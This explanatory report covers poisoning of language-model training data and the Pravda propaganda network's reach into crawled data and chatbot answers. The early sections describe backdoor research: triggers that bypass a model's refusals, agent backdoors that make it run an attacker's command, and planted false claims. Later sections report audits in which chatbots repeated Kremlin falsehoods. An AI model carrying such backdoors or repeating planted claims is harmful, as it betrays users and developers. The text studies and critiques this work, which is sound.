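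Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning, the smaller-scale training that developers use in post-training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. For a given number of poisoned examples, varying the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the backdoor worked. They found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service. Both attacks require access to a developer's fine-tuning data, which somebody who can only publish web pages doesn't have. The researchers mention that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who write such data, though they say few people have studied how practical that would be.

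Adding clean data can even make a backdoor appear. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model had written the lists under an instruction to answer only in German, but the lists contained no German. Every request for a list mentioned the name Michael. The model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, written without the instruction and for requests that did not mention Michael, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts with the name and to none of the others.

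The ordinary lists probably matter because they provide a contrast. If every example mentions Michael, the training data gives the model no basis for linking his name to anything in particular, whereas adding ordinary lists shows what changes when he appears. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists without any ordinary ones produced German in at most 4% of answers. So the number of poisoned examples does not determine the outcome by itself, at least in fine-tuning.

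A backdoor still requires a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a related experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a model on obsolete bird names, which led it to write like someone from the 19th century. With 600 poisoned examples and plenty of clean ones, this happened in 77.3% of answers to prompts containing the trigger. With 100 poisoned examples and the same total amount of data, it happened in 7.7%.

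Web text contains plenty of contrast, so an attacker who poisons pretraining data would probably not need to supply any. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of documents by training a model on that batch alone could therefore find no backdoor, but still end up with one after training on the full dataset.

### What later training does to the backdoor

Souly and colleagues tested how long the German backdoor lasted by training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps. The trigger had worked almost every time at first, and its success rate declined slowly. The speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the earlier training, but they could not explain how. One backdoor initially faded faster than another but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers had only three such comparisons and declined to generalize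 from them.

The researchers also did not post-train their 72 models, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished chatbot. A gibberish backdoor could plausibly survive post-training, since one did in the 2024 study with a million tokens of poisoned text. But 250 documents contain less than half as many tokens, and a backdoor that the base model has barely learned may not last as well as one it has learned thoroughly.

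### Larger models and harder behaviours

The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. The final data mix for Olmo 3, an open model well short of the frontier, had more than 20 times as many tokens. The number of documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant across a twentyfold range of model sizes, which is a good reason to expect it to hold for somewhat larger models, but frontier models are far outside that range. Anthropic's announcement said it was unclear whether the pattern would continue in larger models or apply to more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

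Much of the publicity left this out. Xander Davies and Yarin Gal, two of Souly's co-authors, wrote on their Oxford research group's website that 250 documents could produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". PC Gamer quoted the same words and put "regardless of model size" in its headline. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM* reported that the poison could disrupt models "regardless of their size", though it did explain that the result was gibberish after a trigger. The experiment supports a much narrower claim about one simple behaviour in small and medium-sized models, but a reader who saw only the headlines could easily conclude that 250 web pages can make any chatbot say anything.

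A team that includes two of the same researchers later tested a harder behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The team poisoned only the pretraining text, aiming to make the finished agent run a command of the attacker's choosing when it met a trigger. They then put the models through several stages of clean post-training.

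The backdoor survived at a dose of 0.1% and was stronger in larger models. With a trigger that could appear naturally in a user's request, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for one with 4 billion. A prompt counted as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. A rare string of symbols was a much weaker trigger, succeeding on 10.5% of prompts for the largest model. Ordinary tests of the models' abilities did not reveal the backdoor.

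The researchers then reduced the amount of poisoned data in the largest model's training text, using the rare string. The attack had worked on 20% of prompts in the comparison run with the full amount of poisoned data, but it worked on 1.4% with 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the training text. That is ten times as many documents as in the 250-document result, but they were shorter and totaled about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the earlier 420,000. Even a 1.4% chance that an agent runs a stranger's command would worry a security team. But the attack was far less reliable than the gibberish backdoor, and the 1.4% figure comes from a single training run.

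Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so they did not test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the training set grows. Their results suggest that larger models learn more from the same poisoned data, which would favour an attacker. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable but lacked the resources to check.

The share of bad text still matters for general damage to a model's writing. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted larger fractions of the training text and measured how well the models predicted clean text afterwards. The damage grew steadily, roughly as a power of the poisoned share. They planted no backdoor, so their result does not contradict the 250-document finding. It describes a model that becomes slightly worse at everything, which an attacker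 could not cause with 250 documents.

### False claims in training text

The gibberish experiment is also poor evidence about propaganda, which has to work without a trigger and against accurate text on the same subject.

The closest published comparison comes from medicine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025), Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues inserted false medical articles into a popular training dataset and trained models on the result. The articles were plain text without a trigger. Clinicians judged whether passages the models wrote could harm patients, without knowing which models had been trained on the false articles. The researchers then compared the results with those of unpoisoned models.

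According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 false articles for $5, and the model produced 4.8% more harmful content. The false articles made up 0.001% of the text, and the 2024 gibberish attack survived post-training at the same share.

The effect is real but modest, and some of the coverage made it sound larger. Futurism wrote that with this much poison "the entire training set becomes likely to propagate errors". NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the research, described a "significantly greater risk of medical harm", which is fair if "significantly" means statistically significant. TechSpot pointed out that the finding also applies to medical misinformation already online, most of it written without language models in mind.

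The medical attack used eight times as many documents as the gibberish attack and more than twice as many tokens, but it changed the model's output much less. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things. It fits the idea that competing text protects a model, since the training data presumably contained plenty of accurate medical writing. The result doesn't show how many false articles would have the same effect in a training set ten times as large. Applying the 250-document finding to propaganda would require knowing that number.

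Some other experiments are relevant to that question, but none settles it. Tian and Rizoiu implanted false capital cities in eight models, using 1,000 false statements for each country. In direct comparisons with the true capital, the models favored the false one at least 95.8% of the time. However, in the two models whose training mix they describe in detail, the false statements made up about 35% of the text. In one run of their bushfire experiment, they cut the number of misleading posts from 100 to 25, or 0.44% of the text. The claim that police had arrested arsonists still appeared in six of the model's 12 answers, compared with five of 12 in the matching run with all 100 posts. A single run cannot establish that 25 posts work as well as 100, and even 0.44% is more than 2,000 times the share that was enough to plant the gibberish backdoor in the largest model.

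The bushfire models also show why a false story is harder to measure than a backdoor. Of the 15 answers that claimed arson arrests, only seven gave the figure of 183 from the posts. Others gave 13, 18 or 133. Searching the output for the planted number would have missed more than half of the cases.

There is weak evidence that the poisoned share of the training data matters for planting beliefs. Graf and colleagues kept that share of tokens fixed and found that a planted brand preference was about as strong in their larger base models as in their smaller ones, although the largest was trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. If only the amount mattered, the preference should have been stronger in the larger models, unless it was already close to its maximum in the smaller ones.

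*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how users can plant false but plausible headlines about well-known companies or people in a chatbot through feedback that its developer later uses for training. Before the attack, the model agreed with the planted claims 34% of the time. A hundred poisoned samples produced a statistically significant increase, and success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples and much less on the amount of ordinary feedback. This resembles the 250-document finding and applies to false news, but it comes from post-training, where datasets are small. Ordinary feedback about recipes or homework is also unlikely to contradict a false headline about a company.

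These results may be compatible if the number of documents needed depends on how much accurate text exists on the same subject. A false story about a heavily reported war would then need far more than 250 articles, while one about an invented event in a small town would need closer to 250, as a trigger phrase does.

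## The Pravda network and its presence in training data

The Pravda network is a group of news sites in dozens of languages that copy pro-Kremlin text from Russian state media and from Telegram, a messaging app with public channels. It has no connection with the Russian newspaper of the same name. Its operators have published more than 15 million articles since June 2023. Many of them are about the war in Ukraine, although a model's answers about the war should be hard to change because it is one of the most heavily reported subjects in the world.

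The network is the usual example of "LLM grooming", the American Sunlight Project's name for flooding the web with propaganda so that language models take it in. It is now well documented that the network's articles have reached a major source of training data, but much less certain that its operators built it for that purpose.

### Who runs the sites

The first detailed account of the Pravda network was *Portal Kombat* (2024), by VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online. It covers 193 sites, which the agency studied between September and December 2023 and sorted into three groups.

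| Group in *Portal Kombat* | Sites | First appeared | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local news sites for Russian and Ukrainian places | 147 | 2013 | Russians and Ukrainians |
| Sites named after Ukrainian cities | 41 | April 2022 | Russian speakers in Ukraine |
| Sites with "pravda" in the name | 5 | 2023 | French, German, Polish, Spanish and English speakers |

Sources disagree about the network's age. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) dates the Pravda-named sites to 2022, and Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* gives a launch date of April 2022. But VIGINUM dates the registration of the first of the five Pravda domains, the German one, to February 2023 and its first articles to that June. Writers who say 2022 are probably counting the Ukrainian city sites, which look almost the same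 as the Pravda sites.

VIGINUM connected the groups through their technology. The five Pravda sites shared one server address in Russia, the city sites used addresses in the same range, and both groups had the same browser icon. The agency then used the Pravda sites' addresses to find the older local sites.

The second part of VIGINUM's report describes archived copies of some of those older sites. Their footers carried the logo of TigerWeb, a web development company in Simferopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, beside the Russian words for "development and technical support". Even older copies gave the email address of the company's head, Yevgeny Shevchenko, who had been running local news sites since at least 2013. TigerWeb's website lists its work for restaurants, clinics and sports clubs but not the news portals.

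VIGINUM did not determine who, if anyone, was paying TigerWeb. Shevchenko worked in 2015 and 2016 for a technology enterprise under the Crimean government's information ministry. The agency also found similarities to Inforos, a group of websites that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence. For example, both networks expanded in 2013, nearly stopped, and started growing again around the end of 2018. VIGINUM thought TigerWeb might be a contractor for a Russian influence operation but could not confirm a direct link to Inforos.

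The European Union sanctioned Shevchenko and TigerWeb on 15 July 2025. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643 concerning restrictive measures* (2025) justifies this by stating that TigerWeb "runs" Portal Kombat, VIGINUM's name for the whole network, and that Shevchenko is responsible for actions attributable to the Russian government. The decision does not identify a client either. *Russian hybrid threats* (2025), an announcement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, says the sanctions freeze their assets, forbid anyone to provide them with funds and bar Shevchenko from entering the EU.

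In August 2026, Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation and the investigations firm Molfar said they had confirmed the connection between TigerWeb's infrastructure and the network, according to the Ukrainian news report *ЦПД* (LB.ua, 2026). By then the sites had been publishing under sanctions for more than a year.

### Output and readers

Software fills the sites around the clock with posts copied from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti, and official websites, translating them where necessary. The sites produce no journalism of their own, and nobody seems to check the results. One article on the French site, translated from TASS, called the foreign minister Catherine Colonna "The Column", because her surname in Russian is spelled the same as the word for "column".

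With this method, the first five Pravda sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months in 2023. *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024), by EDMO, a European group of fact-checkers and researchers, found that the operators expanded to more EU countries within weeks of VIGINUM's report exposing the network.

News reports often say that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, which is an estimate from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). Researchers at the project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, chose ten of the network's 97 sites at random, counted the articles each published in 48 hours in early 2025, and scaled the result up to all the sites and a full year. One site, in Serbian, supplied more than half of the articles in the sample. The sample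 left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites combined. The researchers therefore expected their estimate to be too low.

*Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026), published in November 2026, gives better figures. CheckFirst, a Finnish company that investigates influence operations, went back through the archives of every site and removed likely duplicates. By 28 October 2026 it had collected 15.0 million articles from 88 sites in 47 languages. Of these, 6.8 million dated from 2025 and 5.2 million from 2026. That leaves about 3 million for the 19 months from June 2023 to December 2024, so the total for 2024 was probably below 2.9 million. According to Pulse-Z, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, puts the 2024 rate at about 6,000 articles a day, or 2.2 million for the year.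 The American Sunlight Project's estimate was thus too high for 2024, the year for which it is usually quoted, and far too low for 2025.

CheckFirst's figures also suggest that output has levelled off. The sites averaged about 18,600 articles a day in 2025, with a peak of 28,497 on 15 May, and about 17,300 a day in the first ten months of 2026.

Counts of the sites vary because people count different things. The 97 sites in the American Sunlight Project's report had 182 web addresses because the operators had changed their naming system several times and kept the old addresses as redirects. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 150, about 40 of them Russian-language sites named after parts of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

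Few people read the Pravda sites. In November 2023, the five original sites averaged about 31,000 visits each, and the French one had 10,700. The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in all of December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. A month later, it was publishing more than 1,700 articles a day. The American Sunlight Project found Telegram channels for 67 of the sites, and half of the channels had eight subscribers or fewer.

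### The argument for a machine audience

The American Sunlight Project started from this mismatch between output and readership. If the operators keep adding sites that almost nobody reads, the sites may be meant for machines rather than people.

The state of the sites supported the idea. They had no search function, pictures and videos overlapped the text, and the home pages often stopped scrolling. Translation errors, such as "BRIKS" for the BRICS group, recurred across the network. The researchers argued that Russian propagandists are willing to work for a human audience when they want one, and pointed to the polished website of the state broadcaster RT. TigerWeb's sites did little to attract or keep visitors, but they published huge numbers of pages at separate addresses, which suits programs that collect text.

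The researchers concluded that the sites' most likely audience was automated, and that the network "may have been custom-built" to flood language models. They also considered two other motives that could coexist with the first. The operators might want to saturate the web so that people, news sites and encyclopedias came across their material by chance. Or they might be relying on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a claim more readily after seeing it several times, especially from what look like different sources.

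The argument is reasonable but has weaknesses. An automated audience includes ordinary search engines' crawlers, which website owners were trying to attract long before chatbots existed. The researchers also cite the network's timing, because the first Pravda domain appeared three months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But the city sites, which used nearly the same template and method, began in April 2022, and someone registered 30 of the older local sites within a few minutes in November 2018.

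The duplication is also a problem for the theory. The American Sunlight Project found the same English article on sites aimed at North Korea and Syria, and thought such copying could make models more likely to absorb it. It acknowledged that nobody outside the AI companies knew how thoroughly they removed duplicates. If developers remove them as thoroughly as Olmo's developers did, extra copies add little. Translations would be harder to catch, and extra copies might still help sway a chatbot that searches the web.

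### Other explanations

The best-documented alternative explanation is that the network was built to rank in search results. VIGINUM found that the French site did not appear among the first results for broad searches such as "France Ukraine", but reached the top of Google for narrow searches tied to current events, such as "leader palestine syndicate", which are small data voids. TigerWeb sells search optimisation to its ordinary customers and advertises its ability to get sites to the top of Google and Yandex. A search strategy would explain the number of pages and the range of subjects, and the low traffic would mean that the strategy had not worked very well. It would also make the sites easier for chatbots to retrieve, even if nobody at TigerWeb intended that.

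The operators may also want to get around sanctions. Several countries have banned the state outlets RT and Sputnik, and both DFRLab and VIGINUM describe the network as another channel for the same material. A reader in France who cannot open RT's site can open a Pravda page that repeats its text, and a Wikipedia editor can link to that page. This motive explains the copying and the first choice of countries well, but it explains less well the later sites aimed at Mali, Burkina Faso and North Korea, whose governments are on good terms with Moscow.

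Another possibility is that TigerWeb publishes so much to impress whoever pays for it. A contractor that reports the number of articles and countries covered has good reason to add sites and little reason to fix their scrolling. This would explain the Basque site, which had no Basque news when the American Sunlight Project looked at it. But VIGINUM could not identify a client, and without a contract or a progress report this remains a guess.

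Automation alone explains much of the network's scale. Once software can copy, translate and post an article, adding another language takes little work, so a network can grow to 88 sites without an equally extensive strategy. Automation does not explain why someone set up the software, or why they launched a Syrian site shortly after the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

None of these motives excludes the others, and the operators could have begun with search engines and become interested in chatbots later. VIGINUM, the American Sunlight Project and DFRLab do not produce any internal document or statement in which TigerWeb mentions language models, and the EU does not mention them in its reasons for the sanctions. In April 2026, DFRLab called the network "almost certainly intended" to shape models' responses, but its new evidence concerned where the articles had ended up. *Russia's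 wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reports on leaked files that do describe plans to influence chatbots, but they come from a different organisation, the Moscow firm Social Design Agency.

### Links on Wikipedia and X

Wikipedia is a common source of training text, so it could carry the network's claims into models that weren't trained on the network's own sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, a March 2025 investigation with CheckFirst, found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages.

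The problem was less international than the total suggests, because Russian Wikipedia had 922 of the links and Ukrainian Wikipedia 580, together nearly four-fifths. English had 133, French 28 and German 19. Most links went to one site, Crimea News, which Shevchenko had set up in 2013. Many were cited in biographies, articles on local politics or chronologies of the war.

DFRLab thought that similar biographies in several languages indicated coordination. However, its investigation did not show that the operators had added the links, and some of its findings suggest that ordinary editors added them when looking for a source. For instance, after the invasion of February 2022, the Ukrainian articles containing the links focused increasingly on Russian military losses, which the Kremlin would be unlikely to publicise. VIGINUM had found a more suspicious case, in which a user added links to two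 articles from the French Pravda site to a French Wikipedia article on the naval operation in the Red Sea, one day after it appeared. Both Pravda articles were taken from pro-Russian Telegram channels.

A Wikipedia link to a Pravda network article can support a false sentence in the entry and gives crawlers another path to the site, but it does not add the article's text to Wikipedia.

On X, DFRLab and CheckFirst found links to the network in 153 Community Notes, the short corrections that users can attach to misleading posts. Most of the notes cited the network to debunk it. About 25 dealt with a fabricated February 2025 story that Ukraine had secretly paid Hollywood stars such as Ben Stiller and Angelina Jolie. These notes should not count as successes for the network, although a model trained on them would still be exposed to the claim alongside its correction.

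### Pravda articles in Common Crawl

DFRLab's April 2026 audit provides the strongest evidence that the network's articles have entered material that developers use to build training sets. DFRLab searched Common Crawl's public index for pages from the network's main English-language site. The entire archive contained 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

DFRLab attributes the network's success partly to the site's layout, because its robots.txt file directs crawlers to a sitemap of its articles. But ordinary news sites routinely provide the same files for search engines, so the layout shows only that the operators wanted crawlers to visit. The site could also be crawled before November 2024, so being open to crawlers doesn't by itself explain why Common Crawl's intake began to rise sharply that month. DFRLab suggests that Common Crawl's software had started to rate the domain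 more highly.

The 40,000 articles accumulated over about a year. Spread evenly over 12 monthly crawls of about 2 billion pages each, they would come to some 3,300 pages per crawl, or 0.00017%. Even if all of them had been in a single crawl, they would have made up 0.002% of it, or one page in 50,000. CheckFirst counts 2.4 million articles on the English site by October 2026. Even if there were half as many a year earlier, Common Crawl had saved only about 3% of them.

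Data curation would reduce the number further. If just under 4% survived, as in *Olmo 3*, about 1,500 of the 40,000 articles would remain. The rate should be higher for distinct articles, because the Olmo rate also counts repeat captures. But the network's articles are copies by design, and an English translation of a TASS report may closely match TASS's own English version, which could lower the rate.

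DFRLab draws a much stronger conclusion from these numbers. It writes that "training data has already been compromised" and that the articles will almost certainly skew models' future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It cites the 250-document finding, but that finding concerned a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, not false claims that compete with accurate text. The audit did not measure how much of the text on each claim comes from the network. The prediction is most plausible for obscure claims that only pro-Kremlin sources discuss, and for languages with few pages. DFRLab mentions the risk for those languages, but its page counts cover only English.

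Judging by the dates in the audit, Common Crawl releases up to the end of 2024 contained almost nothing from this site, so they are unlikely to be the reason chatbots repeated the network's claims in tests in early 2025. The chatbots could have retrieved the pages while answering, or learned the claims from the state media and Telegram channels that the network copies. Developers' own crawlers may also have visited the sites earlier. The audit's count apparently leaves out the network's previous English domain.

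### Testing whether a model had memorised the articles

Presence in the archive is weak evidence of training, so DFRLab also tested a model directly by giving it the opening sentence of a published article and checking whether it continued with the rest word for word. A model is very unlikely to reproduce a long, distinctive passage unless that passage was in its training data.

The researchers chose the base version of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 because post-training makes this kind of test harder to interpret, and companies seldom release base models of that size. But the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the operators had published most of the Pravda articles, so the researchers could not run a meaningful test on the network that had prompted the study. They tested other state-linked material for comparison.

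| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| RT article about "biolabs" in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a Doppelgänger site | Nearly 10,000 pages by the end of 2023 | No |
| Glassbridge news articles | Pages saved without the article text | No |
| Press release from Chinese state television, March 2023 | Readable text | Yes, almost word for word |
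| Pravda network | Almost all after the model's cutoff | Not testable |

The RT article repeated a false Kremlin claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab attributes the model's recall to the article's many captures in Common Crawl. This is possible, but Meta removes duplicates before training, and other websites may have carried the same text. The result shows that Meta's data contained the article, but not where Meta got it. It also does not show how the model would have answered if asked whether the laboratories existed, because a model can complete a false article from its first sentence and still answer a question about it correctly.

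Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign run by the Social Design Agency, is best known for fake copies of Western news websites. The EU added the agency and 24 of its staff to another sanctions list in November 2026, according to *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* (Martin, 2026). The campaign has a small connection to Pravda. In late 2023, VIGINUM saw 304 automated X accounts from the campaign sharing six addresses from the Pravda sites.

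DFRLab concludes from the failure to reproduce Doppelgänger's text that being in Common Crawl does not guarantee that a page is in a model's training data. The general point is right, but this test cannot prove it. Models memorise only a small part of their training data, mostly passages that appear repeatedly, so Meta may have trained its model on the pages without the model being able to reproduce them. The result is still a reason for caution about the 40,000 Pravda articles, since Doppelgänger had a quarter as many pages in the archive and the researchers could find no trace of them in the model.

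Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media articles through sites made to look like independent news outlets. The sites use scripts to load their articles, so Common Crawl's crawler missed them, and DFRLab found no article text in the archived pages it checked.

The same sites also publish paid press releases, whose text sits in the page's code, and some of these reached the model. One promoted a documentary by China's state broadcaster about the Iraq War, timed to coincide with an American summit on democracy in March 2023. Others were plain advertising, from which the model could reproduce a company's phone number and web address. A web design choice, probably unrelated to AI, had kept out the propaganda on the same sites but let in these press releases, which nobody had written for a language model.

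## What audits of chatbots found about Russian false claims

A model that can finish an old RT article was trained on that article, but most people ask chatbots about events instead of asking them to finish articles. Several groups have tested chatbots by asking about false claims that Russian outlets had spread and counting the answers that repeated a claim or linked to a propaganda site. The published rates of repetition range from 5% to 71%, and differences in test design explain much of that gap.

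### Six audits and their designs

The most widely quoted audit is by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported how ten chatbots responded to false claims that the Pravda network had spread. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) later tested four chatbots on some of the same claims and found that the chatbots repeated false claims much less often. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, counted links to Russian state sources in chatbots' answers.

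Three more audits followed in 2026. The British think tank Demos published *GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine) in July. The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit, released *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) in October. The largest audit, by two Princeton researchers, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) summarises its results.

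| Audit | Where the questions came from | Systems | Web search | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | NewsGuard staff, using 15 false claims from Pravda sites | Ten public chatbots | At least seven cited web pages | Repeating the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Five questions adapted from NewsGuard, eight of their own | Four public chatbots | Left to the chatbot | Confirming the claim; linking to a Pravda site |
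| Maristany de las Casas | 15 questions on five topics, some neutral and some slanted | Four public chatbots | Answers cited web pages | Linking to a Russian state source |
| Miller and colleagues | 50 claims from ten articles by one sanctioned group | Five models, at least one through developer access | On | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate debate |
| Global Disinformation Index | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Two models | On | Repeating the claim, with or without a caveat |
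| Greene and Shapiro | Software, using both propaganda and ordinary news | Five models | Answers cited web pages | Siding with a Kremlin narrative; giving the Kremlin's view uncorrected; citing a Kremlin-linked site |

NewsGuard, Demos and the Global Disinformation Index asked chatbots only about claims that Russian outlets were promoting. The rates they found therefore apply to users who already have such a claim in mind, not to everyone who asks about the war.

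### NewsGuard's one in three

NewsGuard had traced at least 207 false claims to the Pravda network, according to Axios, and its analysts tested chatbots on 15 claims that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. For each claim, they used a neutral question ("innocent"), a question that assumed the claim was true ("leading"), and a request written as if from someone who wanted to spread it ("malign").

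The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%, according to the report, as quoted in Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously*. These percentages are consistent with a total of 450 answers, three per claim from each chatbot, of which 151 repeated the claim. NewsGuard did not publish results for individual chatbots, so outsiders cannot tell whether a few of the ten did much worse than the rest.

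The scoring also made the result look worse. An earlier NewsGuard audit, from 2024, reported that chatbots repeated Russian claims 31.75% of the time. According to BHRRC's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*, that figure covered 181 of 570 answers, including 29 that repeated the claim but urged caution. Without those 29, the rate would have been 26.7%. Alyukov and colleagues object that the 2025 audit also mixed repeated claims with claims that the chatbot had flagged as disinformation. If so, NewsGuard later described the result too strongly when Sadeghi (2025) wrote in *AI and Data Voids* that the chatbots "repeated those claims as fact" one-third of the time.

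When reporters at the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* asked NewsGuard about its prompts, NewsGuard confirmed that it had written them so that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question, and declined to release the full list, according to flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a critical blog post. Leading prompts are a legitimate way to look for weaknesses. Sadeghi describes the method as red-teaming, with analysts playing characters such as a voter or a worried parent. Red-teaming measures how a chatbot responds when testers try to make it fail, but many news reports presented the 33% as the rate that any user could expect.

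NewsGuard's rate also varies with the subject. When it tested chatbots on falsehoods about the Australian election in May 2025, using the same three prompt styles, the rate was 16.6%, according to flyingpenguin.

### The test from Manchester and Bern

On 22 April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, including whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. Three concerned well-known stories that journalists had often debunked, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The other five concerned details that only pro-Kremlin sources had reported, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons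 laboratories in Armenia.

Only 21 answers, or 5%, confirmed a false claim. Pravda sites were linked in 34 answers, or 8%, even though every prompt asked for a list of sources with links. Only four of these used the link to support the false claim. The rest rejected the claim but did not always warn readers about the site. Ten presented the network's version as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one described a Pravda site as an outlet known for disinformation.

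The researchers turned NewsGuard's claims into plain yes-or-no questions, added easier topics and counted only answers that confirmed the claim. The drop from 33% to 5% therefore does not prove that NewsGuard miscounted. Because the changes were made together, it isn't possible to say how much of the drop came from each.

The averages also hide large differences between chatbots. Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links and Grok-2 the other six, while ChatGPT and Gemini supplied none. On three of the questions, Copilot linked to a Pravda site every time:

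- whether a Ukrainian defence official had stolen $46 million;
- whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Armenia;
- whether NATO had facilities and officers in Odesa.

A Copilot user who asked about one of these subjects that day would have had little use for the 8% average.

Gemini confirmed false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers in both cities. It gave 14 of the study's 21 false answers. None of its answers linked to a Pravda site, though another chatbot did cite the network.

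Chatbots have changed since then. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published a quick retest in November 2025, in which ChatGPT and Copilot both dismissed two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested. This is weak evidence of improvement, because Copilot had not linked to Pravda sites on either claim in April.

### Data voids or grooming

Alyukov and colleagues used the pattern of links to compare two explanations. They reasoned that Pravda sites should appear in answers to all kinds of questions if the network had groomed the chatbots, but only where reliable coverage was thin if the cause was data voids. None of the 96 answers to the three well-covered questions linked to a Pravda site, compared with 14 of 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 of 160 answers to the questions about obscure details. The researchers concluded that data voids explained the pattern better.

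They also thought it unlikely that the chatbots had made things up, because several gave the same false answers to the same questions and none invented a web address, as language models often do when they lack information.

The evidence that data voids explain the links is good, since a chatbot with web search usually finds better pages when they exist. The argument against grooming is weaker. Grooming might also work best on obscure subjects, where a training set holds little competing text, so both explanations predict that the network's influence would appear only there. A model that had absorbed a claim in training could also repeat it without any link, as Gemini may have done. Data voids explain the 34 answers with Pravda links much better than they explain most of the 21 false answers.

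An operator can also fill a data void on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but argue that a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure stories, whereas the Pravda sites copy everything. This is a reasonable argument about the operators' aims, but it matters less to chatbot users, because a network that copies everything will fill many voids even if its operators don't target them.

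NewsGuard does not seem to have answered the study directly, but its staff had already accepted much of the study's explanation. In 2024 the company's co-chief executive wrote a commentary titled *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation* (Crovitz). Four months before Alyukov and colleagues published their study, Sadeghi reported that chatbots did well on heavily covered events, such as the massacre of civilians in Bucha, but worse on subjects with little coverage. All the chatbots correctly blamed Russian forces for the massacre except DeepSeek, which gave the Chinese government's position.

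Sadeghi's example of a deliberately exploited data void is the story of Jepp Hansen, supposedly a Danish F-16 instructor killed by a Russian strike in the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025. Denmark's military said that it had no such instructor. Because Hansen was invented, no honest journalist had written about him, and only Russian state media had covered the story. You.com's and Meta's chatbots both repeated it. Both terms apply in a case like this, because "data void" describes the shortage of reliable pages and "grooming" describes the intent to exploit it.

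The main disagreement is about intent. Sadeghi maintains that the Pravda network exists to infect AI models, and cites a January 2025 speech in Moscow in which John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive turned propagandist, talked about changing "worldwide AI". Dougan is associated with a different set of websites, so his speech is weak evidence of TigerWeb's purpose. Counting chatbot answers cannot establish that purpose either.

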